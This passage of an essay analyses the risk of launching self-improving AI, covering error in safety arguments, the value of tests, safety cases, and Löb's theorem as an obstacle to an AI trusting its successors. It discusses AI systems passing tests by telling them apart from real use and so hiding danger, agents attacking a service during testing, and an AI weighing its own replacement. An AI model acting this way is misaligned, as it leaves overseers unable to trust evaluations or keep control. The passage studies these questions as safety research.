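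The physicists had good grounds for confidence without any record of earlier explosions, because they understood heat and radiation well enough to work out a worst case. Nobody has a comparable theory of which AI systems are friendly. Even bomb designers with good theories made serious mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion.

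Estimates of the chance of disaster can go wrong even when there is a record to consult, as NASA's did for the space shuttle. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

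One of the more realistic estimates drew on a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that mature designs and special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky claimed in 2004 that people who give numbers without a calculation are only expressing feelings. His claim fits the managers' estimates better than the safety officer's. AI developers have no comparable record of self-improving systems to study, though they are under similar pressure to keep launching.

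### When a reassuring argument is wrong

Even a careful argument that a launch is safe might contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the fear that a particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, might destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

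P(X | A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the chance if it isn't. Scientists usually report only P(X | A). But the total chance of disaster is at least P(X | not A) multiplied by the chance that the argument is flawed.

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate. Ord and his colleagues note that journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and the true rate of serious error is surely higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

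The size of this floor depends partly on judgement. A bridge is unlikely to fall just because an argument for its safety contains a mistake, so P(X | not A) may be tiny as well. That is harder to assume for a self-improving AI. Suppose a developer has an argument that launching its AI carries a one-in-a-million risk, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed. If the developer would adopt the worried forecasters' estimate of 20% in that case, the total risk is about 1%. This is above the 0.9% at which the launch model for the impersonal view permits a launch.

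A second argument helps if it would not fail for the same reason as the first. If it also has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only one time in 400, and the total chance of disaster falls to about 0.05%. It would fall much less if both arguments relied on the same theory of how AI systems learn.

The formula also limits very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance of disaster, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is 20% if it is flawed, the overall chance is about 91%. That is low enough to make launching better than never launching for someone who counts only the years lived by people now alive.

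### What tests can add

Arguments are not the only evidence, because developers can also test their systems. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), I. J. Good, who had earlier predicted the intelligence explosion, proved that free information never lowers expected utility if the chooser makes proper use of it. If e stands for a possible result and a for an act, then

Σ p(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

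The left side is the expected utility of choosing the best act after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without seeing it. Looking first can't lower expected utility, because the chooser can always ignore the result. It raises expected utility only if some result would change the choice.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models tests as well as safety work. At the start, a system's chance of disaster, r, is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work gradually lowers r, and the developer runs a new test each time r has fallen 20% since the last one. The system passes each test with probability 1 − r. After each result, the developer revises its beliefs about the system and decides whether to launch or wait.

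The average of the seven risks is 50%. If the safety work is left out, passing one test lowers this estimate to about 20%, because dangerous systems seldom pass, and failing one raises it to 80%. A developer who must launch now or never, and who refuses only above 97%, would launch after either result, so the test would have no value. That developer would refuse only after about fifteen failures in a row, with no improvement in the system.

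When the analysis includes safety work and the option to wait, test results affect the decision. Bostrom finds that the best policy is to launch sooner if the system passes and wait longer if it fails. Unless the initial risk is high, the developer typically launches within a year or two. He adds that tests can separate clearly terrible systems from the rest but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

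The model depends on dangerous systems failing tests often, but AI systems can sometimes tell tests from real use. Suppose a system's chance of failing a test is only r/10, so even the most dangerous one passes about nine times in ten. The table shows the average disaster chance after a series of passes, again leaving out safety work and treating each test as independent.

| Passes in a row | Dangerous systems usually fail | Dangerous systems pass nine times in ten |
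|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 48% |
| 5 | 6% | 42% |
| 10 | 4% | 35% |

Even with the better test, the starting assumptions limit what the developer can learn. The lowest risk on Bostrom's list is 1%, so passing more tests cannot bring the average below 1%. Ten tests may also all miss the same flaws, in which case the last nine add very little information.

Good's theorem relies on conditions that a launch may not meet. It assumes that gathering evidence has no downside and doesn't change what is being studied, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. It also assumes that the chooser has definite probabilities. Suppose a developer thinks a system has exactly a 50% chance of being friendly, and scores a friendly launch at 100, an unfriendly one at 0 and holding back at 40. The developer has a test that friendly systems pass with probability q and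 unfriendly ones with probability 1 − q, but it has no idea what q is. It therefore doesn't know whether a pass is a sign of friendliness or of skill at deception.

Without the test, launching is worth 50 and the developer launches. After a pass, the chance that the system is friendly could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the same is true after a failure. Maxmin expected utility goes by the worst probability in the range, so launching is now worth 0 and the developer holds back whatever the result. Judged by its position before the test, the developer would have done better to refuse the test, even though it was free. Researchers therefore need to find out what a pass shows about whether the system is friendly before they rely on one.

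### Safety cases

Developers increasingly use test results to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The claim they defend is usually much narrower than the claim that a self-improving AI would be friendly. In 2025 Google DeepMind published part of a safety case, arguing that its models were not yet capable enough at stealth to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing their own aims. In a sabotage risk report in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Both judgements are about existing models, and an argument that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous stops applying as its successors improve.

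In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) doubt that a safety case still shows that decision-makers understand the decision they are making. (The lead author is Stephen Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who helped draw the fault tree.) Writing a good case used to require that understanding. Now companies are in a hurry, and an AI can produce a document that seems coherent even if nobody has thought it through.

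They propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain the safety argument, predict how the system will behave, respond to challenges and list what they do not understand. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI to write code, and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have designed tests for the decision-maker but not yet given them to anyone, so it is unclear how well the tests would work.

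Barrett and colleagues also suggest that it may be useful to know that people can't understand a highly advanced AI. A developer might be able to establish this before launch even if it could not calculate the chance of disaster. It would then know that its safety case rested on claims nobody at the company could check.

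## Whether a chooser can approve a successor it cannot predict

A developer who can't follow an AI's reasoning may still have grounds to launch it, just as passengers trust a pilot without checking each decision. An AI that rewrites itself faces the same problem, because it has to approve a new version that will think of things it can't. Researchers have mostly studied the AI's problem rather than the developer's, since they can describe a program exactly.

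### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player guessing the next move would choose whatever looks best to a weak player, regardless of which man was moving, but can still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can't predict any of the turns a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but can be confident that the friend will get there.

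The visitor has to know that the friend plans competently, knows the city and wants the visitor to catch the flight. If Kasparov had taken a bribe to lose, his skill would have made a loss just as certain, and an onlooker who hadn't heard about the bribe would have confidently predicted the wrong result.

Making an AI more capable raises its chance of achieving its aims, but gives the developer no information about what those aims are. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI's aims are good, and that it achieves whatever it aims at half the time. It then has a 40% chance of achieving something good and a 10% chance of achieving something bad. If a more capable version succeeds 99% of the time, these chances rise to about 79% and 20%.

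Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the term Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, for how an observer can become surer of a game's outcome while becoming less sure of the next move. An agent that designs a successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that if the first agent could work out its successor's choice in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter. The paper calls reasoning about a smarter agent Vingean reflection. Such reasoning is needed to check an AI general that must run a whole war, but not to check that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement.

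MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper on how to make an agent reason reliably about its future versions. If the first agent reasons badly about them, its good aims may be lost the first time it rewrites itself.

### Rewriting only on proof

A careful AI could change its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that works this way. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, what is known about its surroundings, and the utility it should maximise.

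The proof searcher produces possible rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with a proof about it. When it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite. A rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. If a rewrite would add 5 points and further searching would add 12 on average, the rewrite fails the test and the machine keeps searching. Choosing between launching an AI now and waiting for more research involves the same comparison.

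The main drawback of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is that it must ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time to search for proofs. This didn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thought people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people adopt unproven improvements all the time, and AI companies make every new model that way.

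A proof also covers only what the axioms describe. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution, and a proof based on the same features would not have ruled it out.

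### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a more basic obstacle. It studies agents that build successors much like themselves, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor.

Imagine an AI that controls a boiler and changes the setting only after proving, in a formal system T, that the new setting is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule, so it reasons as follows:

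1. The successor will choose a setting only if T proves that the setting is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So any setting the successor chooses will be safe.

The argument respects Vinge's principle, since the AI doesn't need to know which setting the successor will choose. The trouble is in the second step. Let φ stand for "this setting is safe" and □φ for "T proves φ". The AI needs T to prove □φ → φ for every setting the successor might choose. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

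if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

T can prove "if T proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements that T can already prove. The AI can therefore approve the successor's choice of a setting only if the AI could itself have proved that setting safe.

Suppose T proves that setting 10 would burst the boiler. To be sure that the successor won't choose it, the AI must show that T will never also prove setting 10 safe. Showing this would prove T consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So the AI can't prove that its successor will avoid a setting the AI already knows to be disastrous.

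Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in much the same way. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but doesn't prove φ. Adding the axiom "φ is false" to T then gives a consistent system, T′. T′ proves φ is false, so it also proves □φ is false, which means T doesn't prove φ. But this is the same as proving T′ consistent, which T′ can't do if it is consistent. So T must prove φ.

The AI could forbid setting 10, but it can't forbid settings it hasn't thought of, and the successor is useful largely because it will think of them. The successor may be perfectly safe despite the theorem, but an AI that insists on this kind of proof will never hand control to it.

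### Ways round the obstacle

One way around the problem is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Start with a system T₀ and add the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, which gives a stronger system, T₁. Repeating this gives T₂, T₃ and so on. An AI that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ includes the axiom that whatever T₄ proves is true. But each successor can prove less than its maker, and the fifth uses T₀ and has no weaker system to pass on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods to avoid running out of systems, but said that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

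An AI can also limit its trust to a fixed number of generations. If the boiler will be scrapped after 20 generations, the first AI can start with T₂₀ and the chain will last long enough. But someone must choose the number in advance, and the guarantee ends after that many generations, so this is little help to anyone who cares about the whole human future.

Agents that trust their successors without such a limit can run into a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI wants a button pressed at some point and can prove that its successor will make sure this happens. The AI then has no reason to press the button itself. If every successor reasons the same way, none of them ever presses it.

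The third approach is to accept high probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

The best-known method is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Simulated traders bet on the statements, and the prices of the bets serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Among other things, this leads to a form of self-trust, which is roughly

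P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is at least p) ≥ p

For example, if the AI learns only that its later self will be at least 95% sure a setting is safe, it should now be at least about 95% sure too, without having to repeat the later reasoning. This is close to what the boiler AI needed, except that it gives 95% confidence instead of certainty.

The main limitation of this guarantee is that it holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs can be almost anything, because the algorithm has not had time to make them coherent. The theorem gives no date by which they become reliable, and a developer would need that reliability before a launch. It also covers the beliefs of one program that runs for longer, whereas a redesigned successor might form its beliefs differently or have different goals.

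### Trusting one's own later choices

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions rather than beliefs. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Under some standard decision theories, an agent may prefer to modify even its own later choices.

In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, the agent should refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory, because paying would only lose it $10. An agent that follows either theory therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay on heads.

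Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the act that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent fixes its whole plan at the start, it is easy to prove that it never gains by modifying itself, but this shows little, because no later choice remains for it to trust. Demski and colleagues also prove a result for an agent that makes each choice as it comes and knows only the rule by which it will choose. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself either, but only under strong assumptions:

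- Each modification changes only one of the agent's responses and can't force further modifications.
- The outcome depends on what the agent does, not on how it thinks.
- Learning about one of its choices doesn't change which act is best in another.
- The agent doesn't underestimate how good its later choice will be.

The second assumption would fail if a rival could read the AI's code and treated the AI differently because of what it found there. The fourth is almost as demanding as predicting the choice. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and admit that it nearly violates Vinge's principle.

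*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption and finds that the error carries over into the result without growing. If an agent underestimates the value of its later choice by up to 3 points, it may think it can gain up to 3 points by restricting that choice in advance. The problem disappears only if learning shrinks the error towards zero for every possible modification. But Demski and colleagues doubt that an agent can learn how good a permanent modification is, because it never gets to see all the consequences. People would face the same difficulty with an irreversible launch.

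### Whether an AI would want a successor

If approving a successor is this hard, a sensible AI might decline to build one, as the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People fear an AI that is more capable than they are and has different aims. An AI would have the same reason to fear an improved version of itself, which might pursue other aims and push the original aside.

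The argument is strongest for an AI with a secure position. Suppose an AI scores its present situation at 40, a successor that shares its aims at 100 and one that doesn't at 0. It should build the successor only if the chance that the successor shares its aims is above 40%. But if people are about to replace the AI with a model that it scores at 10, the threshold falls to 10%. Companies replace their models every few months, so an AI that cares about the future may have little to lose by building a successor.

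An AI might also have an advantage over people, because it could change its speed or memory without changing anything else. That would be easy if its aims were written in a separate part of its code. But in present systems, training spreads whatever aims they have across billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to pick them out reliably. An AI that cares only about some result in the world, and not about its own survival, would accept any successor that was more likely to achieve that result, but it would still have to judge the successor's aims.

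Even if Salib is right about careful AIs, their caution wouldn't stop a careless one from overtaking them. The AI systems that helped build their successors in 2026 did so because people told them to, so that work doesn't show what they would choose on their own.

### Evidence in place of proof

Developers have never demanded a proof before training a new model, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly limit them. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of error can trust a colleague's mathematics without first proving that arithmetic is consistent.

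Even researchers who build small self-improving systems have given up on proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind kept the versions that scored best on programming tests, on the assumption that these would also produce the best successors. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, even though programming skill is fairly easy to measure, and much easier than aims.

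Whether evidence is good enough depends largely on how many changes an AI makes before people can step in, because small risks add up. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that makes a million changes in a row. If each change carried an independent risk of a fatal flaw, that risk would have to be about one in 100 million to keep the total to 1%. Tests can't plausibly establish a risk that low, which is why he and others looked to proof.

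The calculation would be too pessimistic if most of the risk came from one shared assumption, such as a theory of how the AI represents its aims. If the theory were right, every change would be safe, and the risk would not grow with each step. Soares and Fallenstein want this kind of understanding, which would explain why a system should behave well outside its tests. They don't expect practical systems to reason entirely by formal logic, but they think the most dangerous self-modifications may need something close to formal verification.

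Developers come closest to the boiler AI's argument when they let one model check the next. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would like to conclude that its successor's reasoning is sound because its own is sound and the successor thinks the same way. A model that reviews its successor may accept a bad argument because it would have made the same one. As with safety arguments, a second reviewer helps much less if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

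By Demski and colleagues' definition, trust matters when the chooser could modify the other agent but chooses not to. A developer who can still correct a system next month only needs to be sure that it won't cause irreparable harm or prevent the correction before then, rather than sure of everything it will ever do. This is a narrower claim than saying the AI is friendly, and people can check parts of it, such as who controls the computers. Once an AI can rewrite itself beyond human control, the developer has to rely on the AI's judgement of every later version.
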